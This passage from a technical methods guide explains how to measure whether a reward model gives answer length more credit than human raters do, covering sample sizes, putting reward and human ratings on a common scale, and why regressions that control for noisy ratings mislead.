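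Participants also rated their reasons for choosing an answer. The ratings were strongly associated with how well they thought the answer did on the same attribute (a standardised association of 0.55), but barely with how much longer it was than the others (0.045). Yet participants tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. Someone who says they chose an answer because it was informative may be reporting their impression accurately without knowing that length helped create it.

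If raters in a padding series call the padded answer more informative than the original, length is affecting their impression. Direct questions are still worth asking if they are concrete ("Would you have preferred a shorter answer?") and come after all the ratings, so that they don't reveal the study's purpose before raters finish. The answers can help explain a slope, but the slope should come from the ratings.

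### Judging an answer against its length

Another approach is to tell raters to allow for length. OpenAI did this when training models to summarise novels (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). If one summary was 100 tokens long and another 200, labellers had to imagine that the first had a "budget" of 100 tokens and the second 200, and say which had used its budget better. The aim was to stop models from learning to write the longest summary allowed. Wu and colleagues report that length then had an insignificant effect on judged quality, whereas an earlier OpenAI project on summaries had found length was a significant confounder.

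The instruction may well have worked, but there is little evidence that it did. They give no estimate of its effect and no comparison with labellers who lacked it. The models also learned from human-written summaries whose suggested lengths were only about 100 to 200 tokens.

Even if raters follow the instruction perfectly, their ratings measure how well each answer uses its word budget rather than how good the answer is. If the 100-word and 400-word answers in the bread content series both make excellent use of their length, they tie. But a reader with a mouldy loaf would much prefer the longer answer, which says what to do about mould, and a reader in a hurry might prefer the shorter. The ratings leave out the benefit of having more room, which the quality slope should include. This would push the quality slope of a good content series towards zero, so nearly all of the reward slope would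 look like excess. In a padding series, it would exaggerate the harm, because an answer that uses 800 words to give 100 words of advice has wasted most of its budget.

The budget question suits tasks where someone else has set the length, such as a 200-word abstract. For an audit of length, it is better to ask raters which answer they would rather have received, taking into account the time each takes to read.

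### How many judgments

Small preferences take many judgments to detect. If raters have no preference, the share choosing the longer version in n independent pairs varies around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed share must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For a study to reach that threshold 80% of the time (80% power), the true share must be 2.8 standard errors from 50% (1.96 + 0.84). Detecting a difference of d from 50% therefore takes n = (2.8 × 0.5/d)² = (1.4/d)² pairs.

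| True share preferring the longer version | Difference in log-odds | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 200 |
| 64% | 0.58 | 100 |

With 100 pairs, a designer can reliably detect only a preference of about 64% or more, which is 14 points above an even split. A result of 55% is compatible with both no preference and a fairly strong one. In the earlier example, careful judges chose the longer answer 62% of the time, and the reward model's scores implied 69%. Distinguishing those two rates takes about 400 pairs by the same formula, if the 69% is treated as exact.

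For ratings, the equivalent formula is n = (2.8 × s/g)², where g is the average gain and s is the standard deviation of the gains. If the longer version gains 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 25, the designer needs about 200 pairs. Published studies are often too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that the most common design at a leading language-processing conference, three workers rating each of 100 items, could reliably detect only effects of about a fifth of the scale or more.

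If ten people judge each of 78 pairs, the resulting 780 judgments are not independent. When one answer's extra paragraph happens to be unusually useful, all ten raters will tend to prefer the longer version, and the result will reflect that paragraph more than length. With k raters per pair and a correlation of r between their judgments, the effective number of independent judgments is the total divided by 1 + (k − 1)r. Broukhim and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between two people's ratings of the same written response. If choices are similarly correlated, the 780 judgments are equivalent to about 250 independent ones, and adding more raters for the same 78 pairs could not raise that number above 325. Pairs drawn from the same graded series are not independent either, since they share a question and much of their text.

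Riley and colleagues reached the same conclusion by simulation. For a fixed number of translation ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice, though they warn that other tasks may differ. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that the better choice depends on the statistic. More items helped when counting which of two models won on each item, but more ratings per item helped when measuring the average error against human scores. A slope is an average gain across questions, so for a given number of ratings, it is better to rate new questions than to rate the same ones again.

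But new questions cost more, because someone has to write and check each series. If preparing one costs three times as much as a rating, and the correlation is 0.24, collecting about three ratings per pair gives the most precise estimate for the money. Designers also need repeated ratings to judge one particular answer. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, a single rating of a response had poor reliability, three or four ratings had moderate reliability, and nine had nearly good reliability.

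The number of raters also matters. Chen and colleagues estimated that the length weight varied between participants with a standard deviation of 0.17, around an average of 0.23. With five raters, this variation alone would give the average a standard error of 0.08, about a third of the average weight, however many answers each rater judged. With 50 raters, the standard error would be about a tenth of the average weight. Experts may differ less than crowdworkers, but a study with only a few raters should report each one's slope separately, so that readers can see whether one person is responsible for the result.

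## Putting reward and human ratings on one scale

Suppose that adding 100 words to an answer raises its reward score by 0.6 and its average human rating on a 7-point scale by 0.15. The two slopes have different units, so it means nothing that the first is four times the second. If a developer multiplied every reward score by ten, the reward slope would become 6, but the model would still rank the answers in the same order. Before subtracting one slope from the other, the developer must convert both to a common scale, such as the log-odds of human choices, the gain from a reference improvement, or standard deviations.

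### Why reward has no fixed unit

In theory, reward has a unit, because score gaps in the Bradley–Terry model are log-odds. But a trained reward model may be over- or underconfident, and the people whose choices it learned from may judge differently from the careful judges in an audit. Some developers train reward models on ratings instead of choices.

Even scorers that use the same scale spread their scores differently. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight language models grade pairs of answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria. The average gap between the two answers' scores ranged from 1.34 to 2.08 points across judges.

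Reward also has no natural zero. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that Bradley–Terry training can shift the scores for each prompt by a different constant, so an answer about bread and an answer about tax may both score 3 but differ in quality. These constants don't affect a slope measured within a graded series, because all the versions answer the same prompt.

Differences in spread between prompts affect the slope. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, then plotted each response's score against its rank. They call a model calibrated if a response's score matches the share of other responses it beats, which would put the points on a straight line. For most prompts the points were well off the line, by an amount that depended on the prompt. These plots compare the model's scores with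 its own rankings, so they don't show whether people would agree with it. But they suggest that a gain of 0.6 could move a response above many others on one prompt and only a few on another.

### Converting to log-odds

The log-odds conversion uses human choices to work out what a gap in reward is worth. The designer collects choices between ordinary pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, and fits

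P(people choose A over B) = sigmoid(k × (r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward score and k is the number that makes the observed choices most probable. Multiplying the reward slope by k converts it to log-odds. If k is 1, the scores are already in log-odds. If k is below 1, the reward model exaggerates how consistently people prefer one response to another, and if k is above 1, it understates this. The slightly underconfident models of Bai and colleagues would have a k a little above 1.

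Suppose 100 more words add 0.6 to the reward score, and k is 0.5. The converted reward slope is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 log-odds per 100 words, which predicts that people will choose the longer version 57.4% of the time. If they choose it 55% of the time, the human slope is 0.20 log-odds per 100 words, and the excess slope is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

The designer should test k on pairs they did not use to fit it. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a "temperature", which is 1/k, for each scorer on 11,026 pairs and evaluates it on 11,535 pairs with different prompts. *WildReward* (2026) uses a slightly more flexible formula, sigmoid(a × difference + b). The designer can leave out b if they randomise which response comes first, since swapping the two responses should reverse the odds.

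The conversion can matter a lot because a scorer can put answers in nearly the right order and still imply the wrong distances between them. Kargi and Salinas used AI judges to estimate how people would rate 55 language models on the Elo scale, where one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. When they recorded each comparison only as a win, loss or tie, the judges ranked the models much as people had, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98. But the ratings were off by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge, and the gaps between strong and weak models were too wide. Replacing these outcomes with sigmoid(β × score difference), where β corresponds to k, reduced the error to 17.9 points.

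**The pairs used to fit k can make the excess look smaller than it is.** If a reward model overvalues length, it will wrongly favour some long answers in these pairs. These mistakes make its scores look less informative, which lowers k and the converted reward slope. To avoid this, the designer can fit k on pairs whose answers are similar in length, or add the difference in length to the formula as a second term.

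Leaving k out causes a different error. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the win rates implied by reward scores with those implied by human votes. It found that reward models overrated some language models, such as a version of Gemma 2, and corrected for this by adding a constant to the scores of the overrated model's answers. This method treats score gaps as if k were 1. If k were really 0.5, a gap of 2 would correspond to a 73% win rate, but the unconverted scores would imply 88%. A reward model that favoured neither language model would then appear biased because its scores were in the wrong unit.

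**One k may not suit every prompt.** *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the same reward score may correspond to different probabilities of quality for a coding question and a creative-writing prompt. Suppose k is 0.8 for coding and 0.2 for creative writing, but a designer uses 0.5 for both. If 100 words add 0.6 to the reward and people's preference for the longer version is 0.20 for both, the designer finds an excess of 0.10 (0.5 × 0.6 − 0.20). The true figures are 0.28 for coding, where the model overvalues length, and −0.08 for creative writing, where it undervalues length. The designer should therefore fit k separately for each broad type of prompt, if there are enough choices. The guide adds that the relationship changes as training changes the assistant's responses, so a k from the start of training may be wrong later. Bai and colleagues likewise trusted their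 scores as probabilities only for responses like those in the training data.

**The same people should judge the ordinary pairs and the graded series.** Careless judging moves the split between choices closer to 50–50, which shrinks the log-odds. If the same people judge both sets, this should shrink k and the quality slope by similar proportions, so the excess slope will be too small but will probably have the right sign. If crowdworkers judge the ordinary pairs and experts judge the graded series, k will be too low to compare with the experts' quality slope, and a real excess could disappear.

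### Do people separate similar texts more sharply?

The conversion also assumes that a given difference in quality produces the same log-odds in ordinary pairs as in a graded series. But two versions from a series share much of their text, which may make the better one easier to identify. The economist Gérard Debreu raised a similar problem in 1960 using the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener choosing between the recordings compares the few details that differ, whereas choosing between one of them and something quite different is more a matter of taste.

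Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this effect in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They gave each model one score and let the log-odds of one related model beating another be a multiple of the difference in their scores. The multiple was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes of one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%.

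One possible explanation is that people make similar errors when they judge similar answers, and these errors cancel out in a comparison. If the errors for similar answers have correlation ρ and the errors for unrelated answers are independent, similarity multiplies the log-odds by 1/√(1 − ρ). A multiple of 1.37 implies a correlation of 0.47. Versions in a graded series may well have more in common than answers from two models, and a correlation of 0.75 would double the log-odds.

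In the example above, people preferred the longer version by 0.20 in log-odds. If the similarity of the two versions had multiplied that preference by 1.37, the equivalent preference in ordinary pairs would be 0.15, and the excess slope would be 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 per 100 words instead of 0.10. When people prefer the longer version, ignoring this effect would make a reward model look better than it is.

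The effect might also differ between a padding series and a content series. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), a study of choice in general, proposes that for a given difference in value, two options are easier to compare when their features are more similar, and easiest when choosing involves no tradeoff. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes a related theory in which tradeoffs between very different attributes make choices more random. Rejecting a padded answer involves almost no tradeoff, because it usually takes longer to read and adds no information. An answer with more information also takes longer to read, but the reader has to weigh the information against the time.

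However, it is unclear whether the Arena result applies to answers to one prompt. Arena scores describe a language model's performance across many prompts, while a reward model scores a particular answer. Bakshi and colleagues also analysed 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. Choices between two summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as choices between a human summary and a model's. But when they analysed the training and validation data separately, the multiples were only 1.02 and 1.08, and choices between more similar summaries tended to be less decisive. They consider the result inconclusive. In one set of Arena votes, choices were less decisive when the answers differed greatly in length, which could offset the effect of shared wording in a length series.

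A designer can check directly whether the k from ordinary pairs suits the graded series by making small edits that don't affect length, such as correcting a mistake, and asking people to choose between the original and edited versions. If a k fitted to these choices is much higher, it is probably the better one to use. The designer should also treat ties the same way in both sets of pairs. Two versions of one model tied in 44% of Arena votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. The multiple of 1.37 leaves out ties, and counting each tie as half a win for each side reduces it to 1.19.

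### Using a reference improvement

A designer who has ratings instead of choices can measure both slopes against a reference improvement. The formulas are

relative reward slope = reward slope / reward gain from the reference improvement,

relative quality slope = quality slope / rating gain from the reference improvement.

Suppose correcting a factual error raises the reward score by 1.2 and the human rating by 0.6, while adding 100 words raises them by 0.6 and 0.15. The 100 words then raise the reward score by as much as half a correction (0.6/1.2) and the human rating by as much as a quarter of a correction (0.15/0.6). The excess slope is the difference, a quarter of a correction per 100 words. It would take 200 extra words to offset an uncorrected error in the reward score, but 400 to offset it in the human rating.

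Both units cancel out, so it doesn't matter if the reward model's scores are ten times larger or if raters use only the middle of the scale. If scores are more spread out for some prompts than for others, making the correction and adding the words to the same answer also cancels much of that difference. But the method assumes that a point means the same thing throughout each scale. If an answer already scores 6.5 out of 7, a correction can add at most half a point to its rating, which would make the extra words look more valuable to people than they are.

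Ratios also become unstable when the reference gain is small. If correcting a trivial error adds only 0.05 to the reward for one answer, 100 words appear to be worth 12 corrections. It is better to average the gains over many prompts of the same type before dividing, and to choose errors that clearly matter to the user.

A more serious problem is that the ratio can be high because the reward model undervalues the correction. In an example from Bai and colleagues, someone asks how US presidential elections work, and the reward models score a detailed answer containing errors much higher than an admission of not knowing. If a model often misses errors, its score will rise little when they are corrected, which makes everything else look overvalued by comparison.

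Using several reference improvements can reveal this. Suppose the designer adds two more and calculates how much reward each change earns per point of human rating:

| Change | Reward gain | Rating gain | Reward per rating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a factual error | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Answering a part of the question that the original missed | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Removing a contradiction | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4 |
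| Adding 100 words | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 |

Here the reward model gives extra words about as much reward per rating point as it gives two of the three references. Correcting errors is the exception, and penalising length would not fix that. If all three references had earned about 2 points of reward per rating point, length would be the exception, and the designer would have better evidence that the model overvalues length.

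### Why standard deviations can mislead

The easiest conversion is to divide each slope by the standard deviation of its scores, which measures how widely they spread around their average. This needs no extra judgments or edits. But it assumes that one standard deviation of reward represents the same difference in quality as one standard deviation of ratings, and whether that holds depends on which responses the designer includes.

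Suppose the standard deviation is 2 for reward and 0.6 for ratings, and that each additional 100 words raises reward by 0.6 and ratings by 0.15. In standard deviations, the reward slope is 0.30 and the quality slope is 0.25, an excess of 0.05. The designer then adds some terrible answers. The reward model gives them extremely low scores, so its standard deviation rises to 3. The ratings can't go below 1, so their standard deviation hardly changes. The reward slope falls to 0.20 and the excess to −0.05, which reverses the conclusion even though the reward model and the raters treat length the same way as before.

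Noise in the ratings causes another error by shrinking the standardized quality slope. Suppose the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 0.6, and rater error adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0, and the quality slope falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so its slope does not shrink. Careless rating alone can therefore make reward appear to rise faster than quality.

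Differences between prompts can also inflate the spread. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* includes a theoretical analysis that gives each prompt's responses their own average score and standard deviation. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that about a quarter of the variation in human helpfulness ratings was between prompts in the HelpSteer dataset, but almost none was in its successor, HelpSteer2. A designer who has to use standard deviations should calculate them within prompts, using the same responses for reward scores and human ratings, after averaging several ratings of each response.

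Ranks avoid some of these problems. Balashankar and colleagues replace each response's score with the share of 100 reference responses to the same prompt that score lower. They prove that any order-preserving transformation of the scores leaves this share unchanged, so the unit no longer matters. But the size of a gain then depends on how many reference responses fall between the two versions. A comparison with people would also require judges to place each version among the same reference responses, which would be expensive.

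### Two answers from one comparison

The choice of scale can change how different two judges appear. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) estimated how length affected choices by people and by AI judges. Its statistical model gives each language model a rating and adds points for features of the answer, including the base-10 logarithm of its length. The length coefficient was 131 for people and 252 for AI judges, so on this scale the AI judges gave length almost twice as much weight. Since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.30, an answer twice as long as its rival gained about 39 points with people and 76 with AI judges.

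The researchers also calculated the average influence of length, which is the coefficient multiplied by the average difference in log length between the two answers. It was 41 points for people and 48 for AI judges. (For comparison, the best and tenth-best models in Chatbot Arena were 50 points apart.) The influences differ much less than the coefficients do because the answers that people compared differed more in length. Dividing each influence by its coefficient gives an average difference in log length of 0.31 for people and 0.19 for AI judges. In a typical pair, the longer answer was about 2.0 times as long as the shorter one in the human data, and about 1.6 times as long in the AI data.

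The coefficient is more suitable for an audit because it compares the effect of the same increase in length. The average influence describes how much length mattered in a particular set of pairs, so it would change with different pairs. Measuring length in standard deviations of each dataset, instead of in words, can cause similar confusion.

Even the coefficients don't show that AI judges would favour length more than people would on the same answers, because the human votes came from Chatbot Arena and the AI judgments from WildBench, which has different questions. The longer answers in one dataset may have contained more useful information than those in the other. The AI judges might also have been more consistent, which would increase all their log-odds coefficients, but that can't be the whole explanation because their coefficients for formality and positive sentiment were much smaller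 than people's. A fair comparison would have both groups judge the same pairs and would include a reference improvement to measure how sharply each group separates answers when length is not involved.

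## Comparing the two slopes

Once reward scores and human ratings are on one scale, the designer can estimate the excess slope. There are three ways to do this, and they can disagree about the same data:

- Separate slopes: fit one line to reward against length and another to ratings against length, then subtract one slope from the other.
- The slope of the gap: subtract each response's rating from its reward score, and fit a line to this gap against length.
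- Controlling for the rating: fit reward = a + b × rating + c × length, and read c as the credit that the reward model gives length beyond what quality justifies.

Controlling for the rating compares long and short answers with equal ratings, which may not be equal in quality. Because ratings are noisy, c can be well above zero even for a reward model that treats length perfectly. Separate slopes and the slope of the gap don't have this problem.

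### Separate slopes and the slope of the gap

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) estimates how much each of several features affects the choices of people and of four AI judges. All four judges favoured diverse citations more strongly than people did. Two of them, the general-purpose models Gemma and Qwen, also strongly preferred longer answers. Skywork, the only trained reward model of the four, barely favoured them.

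Reporting the two slopes separately helps to explain an excess of the reward slope over the quality slope. An excess of 0.3 per 100 words could mean that the reward rises too steeply when added words improve quality (a reward slope of 0.8 against a quality slope of 0.5) or that it stays flat when added words reduce quality (0 against −0.3).

*DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about code, found a correlation of 0.179 between the length of an answer and the gap between its scores (the AI judges' score minus the human score). The AI judges were harsher than people at every length, so the positive correlation means that they were less harsh on longer answers. Length accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the gap. For an audit, the slope of the gap is more useful than the correlation because it shows how many points the gap changes per 100 words.

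If both methods use the same responses, they give exactly the same excess slope, because the slope of a difference is the difference between the slopes. Both depend on the common scale. If the reward model spreads its scores 1.5 times as widely as people do for the same differences in quality, the gap between its scores and theirs will grow with quality, and therefore with length if longer answers tend to be better.

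### Grouping by prompt

The designer should compare responses to the same prompt, because the arbitrary constant in each prompt's reward scores could otherwise create a slope. Subtracting each prompt's averages from its scores, ratings and lengths removes these constants. With graded series, calculating both slopes for each series and subtracting the rating slope from the reward slope is simpler, and gives one excess slope per prompt.

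The spread of these excess slopes shows how precise their average is. Suppose 200 prompts have an average excess of 0.10 per 100 words, with a standard deviation of 0.60. The standard error is then 0.60/√200, or about 0.042, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.18. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same kind of question-by-question subtraction for comparing two language models.

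That interval treats the conversion to a common scale as exact. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can allow for errors in the conversion too:

1. Draw prompts at random from the audit set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Each prompt brings all its versions with it, along with their scores and ratings.
2. Resample the data that set the common scale in the same way, and recalculate the conversion.
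3. Calculate the average excess slope.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The bootstrap resamples whole prompts because versions of one answer are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, 1,200 comparisons came from 200 groups, each covering the six possible pairs of four proposals. Resampling whole groups made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons. Standard errors that allow for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the naive ones, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing evaluations. If only a few people rated the responses, the designer should resample the raters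 as well.

Two slopes can differ significantly even if their 95% confidence intervals overlap. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists inferring no difference from overlap among common misreadings of confidence intervals. If two independent estimates both have a standard error of s, their intervals overlap unless the estimates are at least 3.92s apart (1.96s + 1.96s). But the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so a gap of 2.77s is already significant. In one set of simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, the 95% intervals of samples from the same population overlapped 99.5% of the time. Using overlap as a test would therefore give a false-positive rate of about 0.5% instead of the intended 5%, and would miss many real differences. Intervals of 84% came closest to reproducing an ordinary 5% test.

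Even the 84% rule assumes independent samples, whereas an audit estimates both slopes from the same responses. Suppose the reward slope is 0.70 and the quality slope is 0.50, each with an interval of ±0.13. The intervals overlap between 0.57 and 0.63. But if the audit set includes some unusually good long answers, they raise both slope estimates, and subtracting one from the other cancels this shared error. The interval for the difference might then be 0.20 ± 0.14, which excludes zero.

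### Why controlling for a noisy rating misleads

Suppose true quality q and length L each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The reward score and the human rating each equal q plus separate noise with a variance of 1. The reward model's noise is the error in its scores, which varies from response to response. Length has no direct effect on either the score or the rating.

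Fitting the two slopes separately gives the right answer in this case. Noise that is unrelated to length doesn't change either slope on average, so both are 0.5 and the excess is zero.

Now fit reward = a + b × rating + c × L. Among answers of the same length, quality has a variance of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and ratings have a variance of 0.75 + 1 = 1.75. An answer rated one point higher than another of the same length is therefore only 0.75/1.75, or 0.43, points better on average, so b is 0.43. The total slope of reward on length is c plus b times the slope of the rating on length. Rearranging gives

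c = 0.5 − 0.43 × 0.5 = 0.29.

The regression subtracts only 43% of the quality slope, so the rest looks like undeserved credit for length. The gap method avoids this by subtracting the whole rating, which fixes b at 1.

If a long answer and a short one have the same rating, the long one is probably better, because long answers are better on average in this example. A reward model with independent errors will therefore tend to score the long one higher, which is correct.

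The reverse regression, of the rating on reward and length, also gives length a coefficient of 0.29, which makes the raters appear to overvalue length. A designer could therefore blame either the reward model or the raters, depending on which score they chose as the dependent variable.

Averaging several raters reduces the noise in the rating, but not the errors in the reward score:

| Raters averaged | Length coefficient when predicting reward | Length coefficient when predicting the rating | Separate slopes |
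|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Collecting more responses doesn't help, because it only makes the wrong answer more precise. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced it to about zero, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. Those ratings had a reliability of 0.40, so 40% of their variance reflected the real temperature. A single rating in the example above has a reliability of 0.50, and an average of five has a reliability of 0.83. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false-positive rate of 25%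 instead of 5% even with a reliability of 0.80, a sample of 30,000 and correlations of only 0.2.

A designer can check how much noise in the ratings matters by splitting the raters at random into two groups and regressing one group's ratings on the other group's ratings and on length. The groups should value length equally, apart from chance, so a clear length coefficient would come from noise. This coefficient will somewhat overstate the problem in the full audit, where the designer averages both groups' ratings and so has less noise.

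One correction is to predict the first group's ratings from the second group's ratings and length, then control for the predicted ratings instead of the actual ones. If the groups' errors are independent, this removes the bias and would bring c back to zero in the example. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) does something similar with two AI models' scores for occupations, and the estimated effect of those scores on wages rose from 0.080 to 0.100. The paper presents this as the increase expected from the noise in the scores, but its own estimate of the noise implies a rise to only 0.091.

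Another way to correct for noise in the ratings is to deliberately add more, measure how the coefficients change, and extrapolate back to zero noise. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) applied it to AI ratings of answers in research interviews. The most important predictor stayed the same, but some others were no longer statistically significant.

Both corrections assume that the errors are unrelated to length. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows that if raters score long answers half a point too high and short answers half a point too low, their errors average zero, but the measured difference between long and short answers is a full point too large. Separate slopes and the slope of the gap are also wrong in that case, so the designer has to consider biased raters separately.

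In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges favour their own answers, controlling for human ratings. Nine language models answered 596 prompts and rated one another's answers, and three trained people also rated each answer. As a check, the researchers added length to their regression. The AI judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association effectively disappeared once the regression included the human ratings.

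The human ratings were noisy, with an average agreement of 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If people also rated longer answers higher because they were better, this noise alone should have produced a positive coefficient for length. The near-zero coefficient could therefore mean that quality was only weakly related to length in this data, or that the AI judges gave length slightly less credit than people did. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variability among raters can inflate their estimates of favouritism.

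### The same dispute over pay discrimination

Economists argued about this problem in the early 1980s. They usually tested for pay discrimination by regressing salary on qualifications and gender to see whether men earned more than equally qualified women. Critics proposed "reverse regression", in which qualifications are regressed on salary and gender to see whether men are less qualified than equally paid women.

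When employers overpay men, both tests are certain to show it only if the relationship is deterministic, as Hull (2015) points out in *14.662 Recitation 10*. Goldberger (1984), in *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination*, reproduces figures on race from the 1960 US census that show how badly the tests can disagree. Among men who had finished high school but not gone to college, median income was $5,529 for white men and $3,735 for non-white men, which suggests discrimination against non-white men. But among men earning $5,000 to $6,000, white men had a median of 11.4 years of schooling and non-white men 10.4, which suggests discrimination against white men.

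In an audit, the reward score corresponds to salary, the human rating to measured qualifications, and length to gender. The usual test regresses reward on rating and length, and reverse regression regresses rating on reward and length. To compare the results, the designer has to convert the reverse regression's result into units of reward. In the example above, the reverse equation is rating = 0.43 × reward + 0.29 × L, so one standard deviation of length offsets 0.67 points of reward (0.29/0.43). The usual test implies that the reward model overvalues length by 0.29, and the reverse test implies that it undervalues length by 0.67, while the true value is zero.

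Goldberger shows that which regression is right depends on where the errors are:

- If the measured qualification is a noisy version of the true one, the usual test overstates discrimination in favour of the group with higher average qualifications.
- Reverse regression is correct in that case only if employers set salaries with no random variation. Otherwise it understates discrimination, and the two results give upper and lower bounds.
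- If the employer knows something that the statistician doesn't, but it is unrelated to gender among people with the same measured qualifications, the usual test is correct.

Human ratings of quality are probably best described as noisy. Reward models also make errors unrelated to length, so reverse regression is unlikely to be correct either. A designer could report both estimates as rough bounds, but only with a single rating of quality. Goldberger gives an example with several noisy qualifications in which the two estimates are 2.33 and 1.27 but the true value is 1, which lies outside both.

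He also found a way to test whether reverse regression is appropriate. When workers are compared on several qualifications, the only model he found that justified it treats each qualification as a separate sign of the same underlying productivity. Each qualification should then imply the same amount of discrimination, apart from sampling error. In one national sample, schooling implied that employers overpaid men, while job tenure and experience implied that they underpaid them, and a statistical test firmly rejected the model. Green and Ferber (1984), in *Employment Discrimination*, applied the idea to salaries at a large university and obtained 11 inconsistent estimates. A designer with separate ratings for accuracy, completeness and clarity could run the same check by seeing whether all three imply the same credit for length.

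The disagreement has lasted. Kapsalis, who proposed a version of reverse regression in 1982, still says in *Wage Discrimination* (2020) that the two methods rest on different assumptions about how employers set wages.

### Do AI judges prefer shorter answers than people do?

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, reach a surprising conclusion using a model called Bridge, in which

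judge score = β × human score + γ × features.

The human score is an unobserved measure of how much people like a response. The features include length, formatting and sentiment. If γ for length is negative, the judge rewards length less than people do.

The researchers first obtain the probability that the AI judge will give each possible rating, and convert these probabilities to a single score. They then rearrange the equation to

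human score = (judge score − γ × features) / β

and choose the β and γ that make the actual human ratings most probable. Although the model describes the judge's score in terms of the human one, the fitting therefore predicts human ratings from the judge's score and the features, as in reverse regression.

Maia Polo and colleagues applied Bridge to six AI judges and two datasets. The datasets were about 2,800 BigGen Bench responses that people had rated on a five-level scale, and 5,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena. The coefficient for length was negative for every judge in both datasets, ranging from −0.39 to −0.83 per standard deviation in BigGen Bench and from −0.54 to −2.05 in the Arena data. All 12 estimates were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that AI judges favour brevity relative to people.

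This contradicts the usual view that AI judges favour long answers. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares models' answers, includes a length correction based on that view. Dekoninck and colleagues also estimated a larger length coefficient for AI judges than for people, though from different sets of questions. Maia Polo and colleagues checked GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge, and again found negative coefficients (−0.49 and −0.90). They think the results probably disagree because they compared human and AI judgments of individual responses, whereas the work on AlpacaEval aggregated results for whole language models. They consider comparing individual responses more direct and reliable.

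Comparing individual responses avoids one problem with comparing models, which is that a model that writes long answers may also differ from other models in many other ways. But it doesn't protect against noise. Suppose the judge's score is q plus noise with a variance of 1, as in the earlier example, and neither the judge nor people give length any credit of its own. A regression that predicts the human rating from the judge's score and length then gives them coefficients of 0.43 and 0.29. In Bridge's terms, 1/β = 0.43 and −γ/β = 0.29, so β is 2.33 and γ is −0.67. The negative γ makes the judge appear to favour brevity, although it treats length exactly as people do.

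Noise here means errors about particular responses, such as missing a mistake. Bridge includes no term for these errors. The researchers had some judges rate each response 50 times, which averages out random variation between attempts but not an error that a judge makes every time.

Bridge's own tests don't settle this question. One test subtracted points for a formatting feature from a judge's scores, and Bridge detected the change. Another used simulated judges whose scores depended nonlinearly on features, and the estimates of γ remained accurate unless the nonlinearity was extreme. But the simulated judges made no other errors, and the features were unrelated to quality. Noise produces a false coefficient for length only if length is related to quality, so this simulation couldn't have revealed one.

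Some of the results match what noise would produce. In the simple example, doubling the variance of the judge's noise doubles the false γ. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that probably makes more errors, had coefficients of −0.83 and −2.05, compared with −0.39 and −0.54 for the larger GPT-4.1, though a small model might also give less weight to length. Noise should also make judges appear to undervalue other signs of quality, and all six had negative coefficients for creativity and engagement in the Arena data. However, all six had positive coefficients for bold text, which noise doesn't obviously explain, so these results don't prove that noise was the cause.

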